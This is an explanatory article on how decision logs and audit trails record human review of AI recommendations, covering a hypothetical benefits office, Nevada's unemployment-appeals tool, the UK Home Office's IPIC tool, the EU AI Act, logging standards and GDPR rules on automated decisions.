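# Decision logs and audit trails for human review of AI: what they reveal and how they are gamed

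## What is a decision log, and what is it for?

A decision log is a record with one entry for each AI recommendation that a person has approved, changed or rejected. Software usually writes the entry automatically when the person clicks a button, storing who clicked, what they chose and when. Immigration offices, health insurers, hospitals, police forces and software companies all have work in which an AI system recommends and a person decides. Managers, regulators and courts often take the log as evidence that a person exercised judgment. The strength of that evidence depends on what the software captured, who reads the log and what they want to find out.

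### One case in a benefits office

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system makes 10,000 recommendations a month to grant or refuse claims for unemployment benefit. A human reviewer must approve or reject each recommendation before the office writes to the claimant.

One of the 10,000 concerns a woman who left a warehouse job. Her file holds her application, a statement from her employer and a letter from her doctor. The system recommends refusal because she resigned. Under the office's rules, someone who resigns on medical advice may still qualify, but the short summary on the reviewer's screen mentions only the resignation. At 10.43 the reviewer clicks "approve". The software logs the case number, recommendation, reviewer's name, decision and time, and the refusal goes out that afternoon.

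Suppose this case could have gone to either of two reviewers. One would read the doctor's letter twice and conclude, rightly or wrongly, that it doesn't meet the rule, while the other would never open it. Both would leave the same log entry unless the software records more than those five items.

The office is invented, but Nevada has been building something close to it. The state's employment agency hired Google to supply a tool for appeals against unemployment decisions. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the software compares a hearing transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision, which an appeals referee checks. The agency was about to start using the tool in March 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers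 skeptical* (2026). The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the contract requires the tool's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the appeal documents. The agency's director said that it had fixed both faults.

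At the invented office, a system that was right nine times in ten would still make 1,000 wrong recommendations a month, and the reviewers' job is to find them.

### Human review and how it fails

Human-in-the-loop review means that a person must approve each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes it from review "on the loop", where a person monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and "over the loop", where a person sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance. Only in-the-loop review produces a human decision for every recommendation. Many systems mix these arrangements. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes a design for security teams in which the software does reversible work, such as lookups, without approval. Medium-impact steps require an analyst's countersignature,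 and severe or hard-to-reverse actions require a named approval with a recorded justification. A log of human decisions in such a system omits the work the software did without approval.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. At the benefits office, the reviewer might open the doctor's letter, see that it bears on the resignation, and still side with the recommendation, assuming that the system must have taken the letter into account. Experts are susceptible too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

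Rubber-stamping is approving without examining the case. A reviewer who distrusts the software can still do this because the queue is long. More time per case might therefore stop rubber-stamping without reducing automation bias.

The obvious pressure on the referee is time. Nevada officials told The Nevada Independent that the tool could issue a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it, and an agency spokesperson said that human review could add another 10 to 30 minutes. So the new process may well be slower than the old one for a simple appeal, unless the referee hurries. The headline of Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quoted a warning that the savings would appear only if the review was very cursory. Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) reported that scholars similarly worried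 staff might feel pressure to approve hastily.

At the same 10 to 30 minutes each, the benefits office's 10,000 monthly reviews would take 1,667 to 5,000 hours, or the work of roughly 11 to 33 full-time reviewers at 150 hours a month. If the office employs three, they have an average of 2.7 minutes per case.

### The log, the audit trail and the model card

The audit trail is a wider chronological record than the decision log. It includes system versions, data and access, so that someone can reconstruct a decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes one that links technical events, such as a training run or a changed prompt, with governance events, such as the approval of a release, including who approved it and on what conditions. In the cybersecurity design, the software records nine kinds of event, including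 human decisions, prompts, retrievals, tool calls and denials of access.

Suppose the benefits office's supplier changed the system's instructions on the 12th of the month, and the summaries left out medical letters from then on. The decision log might contain only ordinary approvals before and after the change. An investigator with the full audit trail could date the change, find out who authorised it and pull every refusal since. She would still need other evidence that the change caused any of those refusals because, as Ojewale and colleagues concede, an audit trail can verify the order of events without establishing that one caused another.

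Model documentation is a different kind of record. A model card sets out a model's intended use, test results and known limits, and a datasheet does something similar for a dataset. Ojewale and colleagues describe such documents as curated, static summaries of how things stood at a particular release. The benefits system's model card might give its accuracy in tests, but it will contain nothing about the woman from the warehouse, because it predates her application.

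A log also differs from evidence. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of AI agents, treats logs as mere software output and keeps the term "audit record" for material with rules on retention, access and integrity. It also counts a human decision as evidence, and calls for storing it with the approver's authority and the information the approver was shown.

Even a well-kept record can omit the most important step, which is how someone got from the inputs to the decision. Brandes (2026) observes in *Record Sufficiency*, an independent preprint, that organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and outcome, but less often record which rule someone applied, to which material and with what limits. In the warehouse case, the file contains the doctor's letter and the log contains the refusal, but neither records why the letter didn't count.

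### What accountability requires

Organisations often justify logs on the grounds that they create accountability. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines this vague term narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what they did, the forum may question them and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, though not that they be imposed, because an actor who cannot face any is merely supplying information.

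A log can provide some of this. It identifies an actor, though perhaps not the right one. The reviewer clicked, but a supplier designed the summary and a manager decided how many reviewers to hire. Bovens calls this the problem of "many hands", where outsiders can't work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. The log also provides part of an explanation. It shows that the reviewer approved a refusal at 10.43, but it shows why only if the software prompted for a reason and the reviewer gave a true one.

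The other parts of accountability have to come from outside the log. If nobody with standing to ask questions opens the log, there is no forum. Questioning works only if the reviewer is available and can remember one claim among hundreds. Judgment needs a standard for what the reviewer should have done, and an ordinary log doesn't record the right answer. Consequences depend on employment contracts, statutes and courts. Bovens similarly argues that open government gives forums the information they need, but that publishing it does not oblige anyone in particular to scrutinise it. A decision log helps mostly with the first of the tasks Olsen lists in a 2015 passage quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*: establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and building the capacity to sanction.

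Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping, and to 1085, when William I required English property holders to count their possessions for him. Subjects then answered to their ruler, whereas in modern usage authorities answer to citizens. A decision log can support either kind of accountability, depending on who gets to read it.

### Four readers

The benefits office's manager reads the log to check whether the reviewers are doing their jobs, which in practice may mean checking how fast the queue is moving. Bovens notes that middle managers hold their staff to account and must also answer to their own superiors. A tidy log is therefore useful to the manager even if the reviews were poor.

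An auditor or regulator asks whether the office followed the rules. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives a medical example in which regulators and compliance officers interpret reports and audit findings against formal requirements and set aside local clinical preferences. Such a reader would object to a missing approval at once, but might not object to a badly reasoned refusal if its entry was complete.

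The claimant wants to know why she lost, whether anyone read her doctor's letter and what she can do about it. She probably has little interest in how the model works. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that people care more about the purpose, role and outcome of the whole process that affects them. Records written for official purposes can be of little use to her. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed under the EU's Digital Services Act to explain why they restricted content or accounts. In 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the platform's chosen rule. The sample is tiny, and a language model coded the statements while Brandes checked its work, so the figure is best taken as an illustration.

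A court asks whether the office reached its decision lawfully. Under English administrative law, from which Cobbe and colleagues draw their approach, courts mostly review the process rather than the merits. They ask whether the official considered all the relevant information, and whether the official took advice, which is allowed, or handed the decision over entirely, which is not. These questions matter even more in Nevada because, according to Fordham IPLJ, a district court there cannot substitute its own judgment for the appeal referee's. That deference assumes the referee exercised judgment. If the referee only signed, the court would in effect be deferring to the software, and it couldn't tell this from a bare log entry.

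These readers can reach different but reasonable verdicts on the same entry. Bovens calls this the problem of "many eyes", where forums demand different information and apply different criteria. Giving every reader all the information won't solve it. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information, or the wrong kind, can make a process opaque, and they ask for records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the forum in question.

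### Three uses that people confuse

Reconstructing a case means examining a single decision. If the claimant appeals three months later, the office needs to know what the summary on the screen contained that morning, which version of the system wrote it and whether the reviewer opened the letter. This requires detailed records, most of which are in the audit trail. Cobbe and colleagues stress that the record must capture what actually happened, since day-to-day practice tends to drift from the written procedure.

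Measuring reviewers requires the same fields across thousands of entries, plus a source outside the log that identifies which recommendations were wrong. If one reviewer approves 97% of recommendations and a colleague approves 88%, the difference doesn't mean the colleague is more careful. She may have received worse recommendations, or she may be rejecting good ones.

Proving compliance means showing an outsider that a required step took place. For this, the office needs a record of 10,000 approvals or rejections, each with a name and a time, and no gaps. This is the easiest of these uses to satisfy, and people readily mistake proof of compliance for evidence of careful review. The designers of the cybersecurity system claim that their tiers of approval map directly onto the human-oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper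 on durable records of AI decisions, takes the more cautious view that logging can support oversight but does not meet that requirement by itself. The cautious view seems right, because a tier system determines who has to sign, while Article 14 also concerns the overseer's competence, authority and ability to override the machine.

The office with three reviewers and 2.7 minutes a case could pass a check for missing signatures every month. Its log would contain a correctly dated entry for the warehouse claimant even if nobody had opened her doctor's letter.

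## What does an entry record, and what does it leave out?

The warehouse claimant's entry held only a case number, a recommendation, a reviewer's name, a decision and a time. The benefits office's software could easily have stored far more, because most of the missing facts passed through it. It could have kept a copy of the summary it showed the reviewer and recorded when it opened the file.

The table shows a full entry for the same claim. For each field, the right-hand column gives a question that an investigator couldn't answer if the office left that field out.

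| Field | Sample entry | Question lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | UB-20417 | Which claim did this decision settle, and which other records belong to it? |
| Reviewer | R-112, authorised to approve refusals | Who decided, and did that person have the authority? |
| Model version | 3.2 | Did similar claims with different results go through the same system? |
| Prompt version | 14, in use since 12 May | Did the supplier change the system's instructions before the bad refusals began? |
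| Inputs | Application, employer's statement, doctor's letter | Did the system have the letter at all? |
| Recommendation | Refuse: resigned without good cause | Did the reviewer follow the system or depart from it? |
| Confidence | 0.71, not on screen | Did the system rate this as a doubtful case, and did the reviewer know? |
| Screen | Saved copy of the summary, which mentions the resignation but no letter | Could the reviewer have spotted the problem without opening the file? |
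| Time opened | 19 May, 10.42.20 | How long did the reviewer have the case open? |
| Documents opened | None | Did anyone look at the letter? |
| Time decided | 19 May, 10.43.05 | Which evidence had arrived by then, and which rules applied? |
| Decision | Approved unchanged | Did the reviewer accept, change or reject the recommendation? |
| Reason | "Resigned, no good cause", typed at 16.50 | What ground did the reviewer give, and when? |
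| Later outcome | Claimant appealed on 18 August; referee granted the claim on 6 October, citing the letter | Did the refusal stand up? |

Some of these fields are much more useful together. If the inputs include the doctor's letter and the saved screen doesn't mention it, the summary is at fault. If the inputs lack the letter, someone may have failed to scan it. An investigator with neither field would probably blame the reviewer, because the reviewer's name is the only thing every log contains.

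The confidence score is the software's estimate of how likely its recommendation is to be right. A score of 0.71 can be read as a 71% chance only if about 71 in every 100 recommendations with that score turn out to be correct, which the office would have to check. The entry should also record whether the reviewer could see the score, because she can't be faulted for ignoring a low score she wasn't shown.

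The two times show how long the case was open, which was 45 seconds, not how long the reviewer spent thinking about it. If a case was open for 20 minutes, she may simply have been away from her desk. The list of opened documents is stronger evidence, but only of what she didn't read. If she never opened the letter on this system, she didn't read it there, but opening it wouldn't prove that she read it.

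Outcomes arrive late, and only for a minority of cases. Most refused claimants may never appeal, and someone who wrongly receives a benefit has no reason to. An empty outcome field therefore doesn't mean the decision was right. A successful appeal doesn't always mean the reviewer made a mistake either, since the claimant may have produced new evidence. The sample entry avoids that ambiguity by recording what the referee relied on.

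### What a click proves

An entry usually looks something like "R-112, 10.43, approved". It shows only that someone using R-112's account selected "approve" at 10.43. To treat this as a considered human decision, a reader has to assume that R-112 was at the keyboard, that she saw this case and wasn't approving forty at once, that she looked at the evidence, and that she agreed with the recommendation. The word "approved" is also ambiguous, since one reviewer may mean that the refusal is correct and another that nothing on the screen looked obviously wrong.

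Requiring a written reason may not solve this, because people often write the reason after they have made the decision, sometimes long after. At 2.7 minutes a case, the reviewer in the table would have dealt with more than a hundred other claims between the click at 10.43 and the typing at 16.50. Asked why she refused this one, she looks at the entry, sees a resignation and a refusal, and writes down the rule that connects them. She may sincerely believe that this was her reason, even if she was actually swayed by the length of the queue, the system's good record that week, or three similar claims in a row just before.

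In this case the other fields cast doubt on the reason. Finding "no good cause" means considering what cause there was, and the only document about that was the letter she didn't open. A reason is better evidence if the reviewer writes it before she decides, and better still if it contains a detail that she could have got only from the file. "Doctor's letter advises lighter duties, not resignation" might be a wrong reading of the rule, but the summary on her screen could not have supplied it. The recommendation itself supplied "resigned, no good cause", almost word for word. (Reviewers also learn to fill the box with stock phrases.)

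### The records around the entry

Recording that a system used prompt version 14 doesn't help an investigator if nobody kept that prompt, so Ojewale and colleagues want the trail to begin long before a reviewer opens a case. Their framework for large language models, the AI systems that read and write text, lists what to record from the collection of training data to monitoring after release.

The benefits office would buy its model from a supplier, so its own trail would start with its choice of model. Under the framework, the office would record the exact model and release, how it gets access, the licence terms, who owns the system inside the office, and which uses the office meant to allow or exclude. When someone adapts the model, the office should number each version of the prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety rules, and record who changed each one and when. It should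 also record test results, what the tests covered, and which limitations people knew about when they signed off.

Ojewale and colleagues ask for five properties in such a trail. It should:

- cover every stage, including handovers between organisations;
- put events in time order;
- prevent later changes to entries, or make them detectable;
- let auditors search it, with clear permissions;
- store approvals, waivers and their reasons next to the technical data, so that they don't stay in someone's email.

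The approvals in that last item are mainly of releases or datasets. A reviewer's approval of one refusal is a smaller event, and an organisation could follow much of the framework while recording very little about individual reviews. One of Ojewale and colleagues' two invented cases shows why it needs records of both. A health system uses an assistant that drafts visit notes and follow-up plans, which clinicians can accept, edit or overwrite. Months later, its safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results. To find out whether the assistant contributed, investigators need to know which version, prompt templates and settings were in use at each visit, and how often clinicians accepted its drafts with minimal edits. Ojewale and colleagues argue that in many current deployments these details are scattered across supplier documents, system settings, experiment trackers and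 email threads. Because the case is invented, it doesn't show how much a proper trail would improve an investigation.

A more recent preprint, Chernov's *Brain API* (2026), does measure the difference. It describes software that chooses among several ways of carrying out a request and stores a "decision artifact" for each choice. The artifact includes the request, the version of each policy, the conditions at the time, the options the software considered, and why it eliminated some. Chernov compared this with an ordinary admission log, which records whether a gatekeeping program let through one proposed change to a computer system. An auditor could answer all six of Chernov's audit questions from the artifact but only two from the log.

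Chernov built the richer system and also set the questions. Some gap was close to inevitable, because a question about alternatives can't be answered from a log that names none. However, the decisions came from an outside source, a public library of 49 policies for managing computer clusters. The prototype matched the library's published verdicts in all 42 test cases that Chernov could encode, although its rule language could express only 28 of the policies. A second set of policies then exposed three defects. One, an assumption that anything not forbidden was allowed, would have reversed every authorisation policy in that set. Presumably the artifact would have documented those reversed decisions in full, so a complete record doesn't show that a decision was correct.

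Chernov tested automated policy decisions but no human reviewers, which is the more serious limitation for human review. Anyone can rederive each of those decisions from its artifact alone, because the same rule applied to the same facts gives the same result. At the benefits office, an investigator with the saved inputs and versions could rerun the AI system to see whether it still recommended refusal, allowing for some variation in its output, but she couldn't rerun the reviewer's judgment. A richer entry would establish what information the reviewer had, but the investigator would still depend on the reviewer's own account of how she interpreted it.

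### Accepting and rejecting at the Home Office

Whether an entry includes a reason can depend on whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the AI's recommendation. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action its staff should consider next. *Automating the hostile environment*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in October 2024, reports that officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. The report is based on training materials and other documents that the Home Office disclosed after a year of freedom-of-information requests. Privacy International asked what would stop officials with heavy caseloads from rubber-stamping recommendations when looking at them critically meant more work.

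The Home Office gave its account of IPIC to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, and the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) reproduces it. IPIC applies "business rules", which include or exclude cases on set conditions, and returns the results in order of priority. The Home Office says the tool is not trained, so it is simpler than the benefits office's system. A member of staff then accepts the recommendation if the action is appropriate or rejects it if it isn't. The Home Office says it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It adds that accepting a recommendation doesn't make the action happen, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system.

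This reply doesn't contradict Privacy International's account of the form, because an office can encourage rejections in its user guide and still make each one take more effort. Even without a target for acceptances, caseworkers could be short of time, which is the pressure Privacy International had in mind. The extra step in the casework system could be a safeguard if the person doing it looks at the case again, but if they only copy the recommendation across, it just adds a click. An IPIC entry marked "accepted" wouldn't show which of these happened, or even whether the action took place.

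The unequal form also means that an auditor could read why caseworkers disagreed with IPIC but not why they agreed, and any rubber-stamping would be among the agreements. The different periods for changing a decision could distort the log further. Once the shorter period has run out, a caseworker can still change a rejection to an acceptance, but not the reverse. If the software keeps only the final version of each entry, these late changes can only raise the share of acceptances. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since an acceptance starts further work and a rejection may not. Still, an auditor could tell how much the late changes mattered only if the software kept every version of each entry.

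The manuals and training guides show how the Home Office designed the tool, but they don't establish how caseworkers behave. Busy caseworkers plausibly take the easier option, but measuring the effect would require comparing their decisions with and without the extra work. In its first reply to the freedom-of-information request behind the ICO's decision, the Home Office said that it checks all data and business rules every year, using a random sample of data from a feature or rule. That sounds like a check on the tool, and it might not catch a caseworker who accepts everything.

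The two sides also disagree about what the tool recommends. Privacy International found that the training materials refer to the EU Settlement Scheme, bail conditions and deportations. The Home Office says IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should take up next, and never whether to grant an application or bail. The ICO accepted this explanation in November 2024, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of some documents, so its acceptance is not a finding that the human reviews were adequate.

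In that dispute, the person who complained to the ICO had asked what information a caseworker receives when IPIC makes a recommendation, which is the most important field in the sample entry. The Home Office at first refused, then released some material with redactions. It argued that migrants could use the details to make their own cases look like a low priority, and the ICO upheld the redactions.

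### The complaint to the Information Commissioner

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International filed a complaint with the ICO about IPIC and a related tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office uses to review whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported Home Office figures showing that staff used this second tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023.

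The tagging tool shows another gap in a log of approvals. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, reviewers can only accept or reject the tool's recommendation, which is typically to keep the tag or move the person to a device that isn't fitted to the body. The tool separately calculates a "harm score" that determines how long the person must stay on each device. Privacy International argues that this score appears to involve no meaningful human decision. If so, even a complete log of the reviewers' acceptances and rejections would omit the calculation that set how long each person had to stay on a device.

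The legal claims in Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* include inadequate human review, poor information for the people affected, and the lack of a clear legal basis. The group asked for an enforcement notice to stop the Home Office from processing personal data through either tool. Computer Weekly reported in August 2025 that the ICO was investigating. As of 30 May 2026, Privacy International's page on the case recorded no outcome, and the ICO doesn't appear to have announced one since.

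We can't infer much about the likely result from the delay. In an earlier dispute over a GPS tagging pilot, the ICO was talking to the Home Office from August 2022, after Privacy International raised concerns, according to The Independent's *Home Office pilot that put ankle tags on migrants*. The ICO issued an enforcement notice around a year and a half later, in early 2024. In October 2026, UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* relayed a Guardian report on a study by the Open Rights Group, another campaign group, that also named IPIC. The Home Office responded that AI does not replace human decisions.

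In 2026, the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a system for searching border watchlists. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, the department launched Helios without a proper way for staff to report and correct wrong information. By March 2026, officers had raised more than 6,500 incidents through a temporary reporting system, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. The reprimand doesn't decide anything about IPIC, but it shows a limit of the "inputs" field, since a log can accurately record the information an officer saw even if that information was false.

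### The price of a fuller entry

If a written reason takes 30 seconds, explaining all of the benefits office's 10,000 monthly decisions would take 83 of the 450 hours its three reviewers work. If reviewers reject 5% of recommendations and explain only those, the typing takes about four hours. This is a decent argument for the IPIC arrangement, and the explanations would also help whoever maintains the system to fix it. But it also means a reviewer can save 30 seconds, nearly a fifth of her average time per case, by approving a recommendation instead of rejecting it.

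The office could remove that incentive by asking for reasons in a random tenth of cases, whichever way the reviewer decides. That would take about eight hours a month. The software should draw the sample when the case opens and ask for the reason before it shows the two buttons, so that the reviewer can't avoid the question by approving and has less opportunity to justify a choice she has already made. The other nine-tenths of decisions would have no written reason, which would put any claimant who appeals one of them at a disadvantage. The office might accept that for small awards and require a reason for every refusal that leaves someone without an income.

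The software can fill in most of the other fields, so they take none of the reviewer's time. Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead of their own logging library as modest. That seems believable for the software, but someone also has to keep old versions of prompts and models available, and a supplier may not agree to do that.

Privacy is harder to deal with. A full entry for the warehouse claimant could put a second copy of her doctor's letter in a log that managers, auditors and software engineers may be able to search. In its complaint, Privacy International objects that IPIC requires no explanation when officials accept its recommendations, which amounts to asking for a fuller record, but also that the Home Office processes too much sensitive data and keeps some of it too long. The group says the department may keep some IPIC data for at least five years after deleting all other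 relevant personal data, and that the tagging tool appears to have no retention limit.

The benefits office could reduce the conflict by storing a reference to the exact version of the letter and leaving the letter in the case file. Fewer people could then read it. The reference would stop working if the office deleted the file, so it would have to keep the file at least until the appeal deadline had passed. It would also need to save the on-screen summary itself, since that may exist nowhere else.

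The fields that reveal most about the quality of a review also monitor the reviewer most closely. Opening times and lists of documents could help the claimant show that nobody read her letter. But a manager could use them to rank staff by speed and discipline the slowest, who may be the only ones opening the letters. It would be sensible for the office to release these fields for a contested case or a planned audit and keep them off the manager's daily dashboard. An experienced reviewer may have a good reason for deciding in 45 seconds, and she should be able to explain it before anyone draws a conclusion from the timestamps.

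## What must be logged by law, and does a logged approval prove human involvement?

The laws that apply to a decision like the warehouse claimant's may require an organisation to record what its AI system did, to make sure that a person exercised judgment over the result, or both. Few of these laws require the log fields that reveal most about a review, such as which documents the reviewer opened.

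### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists such systems by use, including software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The benefits office's system would therefore count if the office were in the EU. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Under Article 12 of the Act, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*, online edition of the Act). The relevant events are those that help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, to monitor it after it goes on the market, and to let the organisation using it watch how it operates. The supplier has to work out which events those are.

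Article 12 requires the names of human reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The log must include when each use of the system started and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm such a match separately before anyone acts on it. Even for these systems, Article 12 doesn't require a record of what the verifiers compared or how long they took.

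Article 12 doesn't expressly require the benefits office's log to include a reviewer's name, reasons or time spent. The five-item entry from 10.43 already goes further, because it names the reviewer. A supplier could read the article more broadly and treat overrides as relevant events, which seems sensible because a sudden rise in them may be the first sign of a fault. One could make a similar case for recording very fast approvals, but a supplier who left them out would not obviously be in breach.

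Article 14, which covers human oversight more generally, requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a log entry showing that an overseer used those abilities in a particular case. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, a legal commentary published in August 2026, nevertheless treats the oversight duty as substantive rather than procedural, and warns that an employment system can be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision.

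Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and users, respectively, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. In the warehouse case, the six months would run from 19 May to 19 November. The log would still exist at the time of the referee's decision on 6 October, but an office that kept it only for the minimum period could delete it about six weeks later, possibly before a court saw it. The office would have trouble arguing that six months suited a system whose decisions people can contest for longer.

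The retention duty covers only logs that the high-risk AI system itself generates. If reviewers click "approve" in separate casework software, a supplier or office could argue that the duty doesn't cover records of those approvals.

None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them in 2026. According to the annotated text of the AI Act's *Article 12*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Annex III duties were originally due to start in August 2026.

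### Two standards still in progress

Article 12 gives little detail about which events to record, so suppliers will probably look to technical standards. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a supplier that complies with it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. If the standards don't call for recording the reviewer's reasons, many suppliers presumably won't record them.

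ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard for AI system logging. The consultation draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives a "user override event" as an example of what a log entry might record. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association, lists routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight as possible triggers for an entry, and describes the oversight trigger as an intervention by a user or operator. An override clearly fits that description, but an unchanged approval fits less easily. The ISO/IEC draft does allow logs to include decisions made with a human in the loop.

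VDE's list of what a log entry must record is mostly error details and the steps the system took to recover, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. It doesn't include a reviewer's reasons or reading time. The draft's documentation rules may help an auditor more, because they require the supplier to explain and justify its criteria for choosing which events to log and to specify any interaction with human controllers. The auditor could at least ask why the supplier left out review times.

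The draft European standard prEN 18229-1, in the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), ties logging more closely to the AI Act. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or supplier to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An investigator could establish all this for the warehouse claim without learning whether R-112 read the doctor's letter. The draft has a clause on the people involved in review, but only in the part on remote biometric identification.

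CEN's draft is stricter about retention. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the supplier would have to arrange for logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, so six months might well be too short for some refusals.

Neither standard was final in June 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that month that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had entered public enquiry, when national standards bodies comment. The international standard's status has since become less clear. *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026), a project page from the German standards institute, cites it as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests that ISO has published it or is about to. But a European tracker still lists *Artificial intelligence — AI system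 logging* (ISO/IEC) as a final draft, and DIN gives the same label to the European adoption of that standard. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the separate European standard, prEN 18229-1.

### When a human signature doesn't count

Data protection law already applies a separate test to these decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent, and these require safeguards.

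Article 22 doesn't apply if a person genuinely made the decision, so an organisation has a good reason to claim that one did. Its own decision log is the easiest evidence to produce.

The Court's best-known ruling on Article 22 concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and explained the method in broad terms, but it refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

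The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) rejected that defence. The score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant credit. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to the applicant, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it lacked the information.

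A claimant at the benefits office could try to use this reasoning. If reviewers nearly always follow the recommendation, she might argue that the recommendation was the real decision and that the click afterwards changed nothing. The office could reply that the ruling depended on three separate parties, whereas it runs the system and reviews the output itself, so it can't send her elsewhere for an explanation. That is a fair distinction, and the CJEU did rely on the three-party arrangement. The court didn't examine what any bank employee had done with a score, so the ruling doesn't establish how carefully a reviewer must look. But the ruling makes it hard to argue that a decision escapes Article 22 merely because a person took the last step.

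### The UK's definition

The UK has since moved away from the EU's general prohibition. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make solely automated decisions more freely if they provide safeguards. The new law defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

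The regulator's reading of that phrase is in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making). A human should:

- assess the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
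- take into account the relevant data and factors.

The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Suppose the benefits office had someone properly check 200 of its 10,000 decisions before they went out, and sent the rest automatically. Those 9,800 would still be solely automated. Designing the software doesn't count as involvement either, because the designers finished their work before the claimant applied.

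A later appeal doesn't count as human involvement in the original decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision and helps determine whether it is solely automated, from human intervention, a review that someone can request after a solely automated decision. The referee exercised judgment when granting the warehouse claim in October, but this doesn't change how much judgment went into refusing it in May.

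The distinction matters for this claim because a doctor's letter contains health data. A UK office that bases a solely automated decision even partly on such data needs either the claimant's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a condition of substantial public interest. If a person meaningfully reviews the decision, these extra restrictions don't apply, though the ordinary rules on health data still do.

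The guidance could still change. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned to publish the final version that summer, followed by a statutory code that would probably not take effect until 2027. The ICO does not appear to have published the final version. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* still described the code as forthcoming on 9 November 2026.

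### What evidence would satisfy a regulator?

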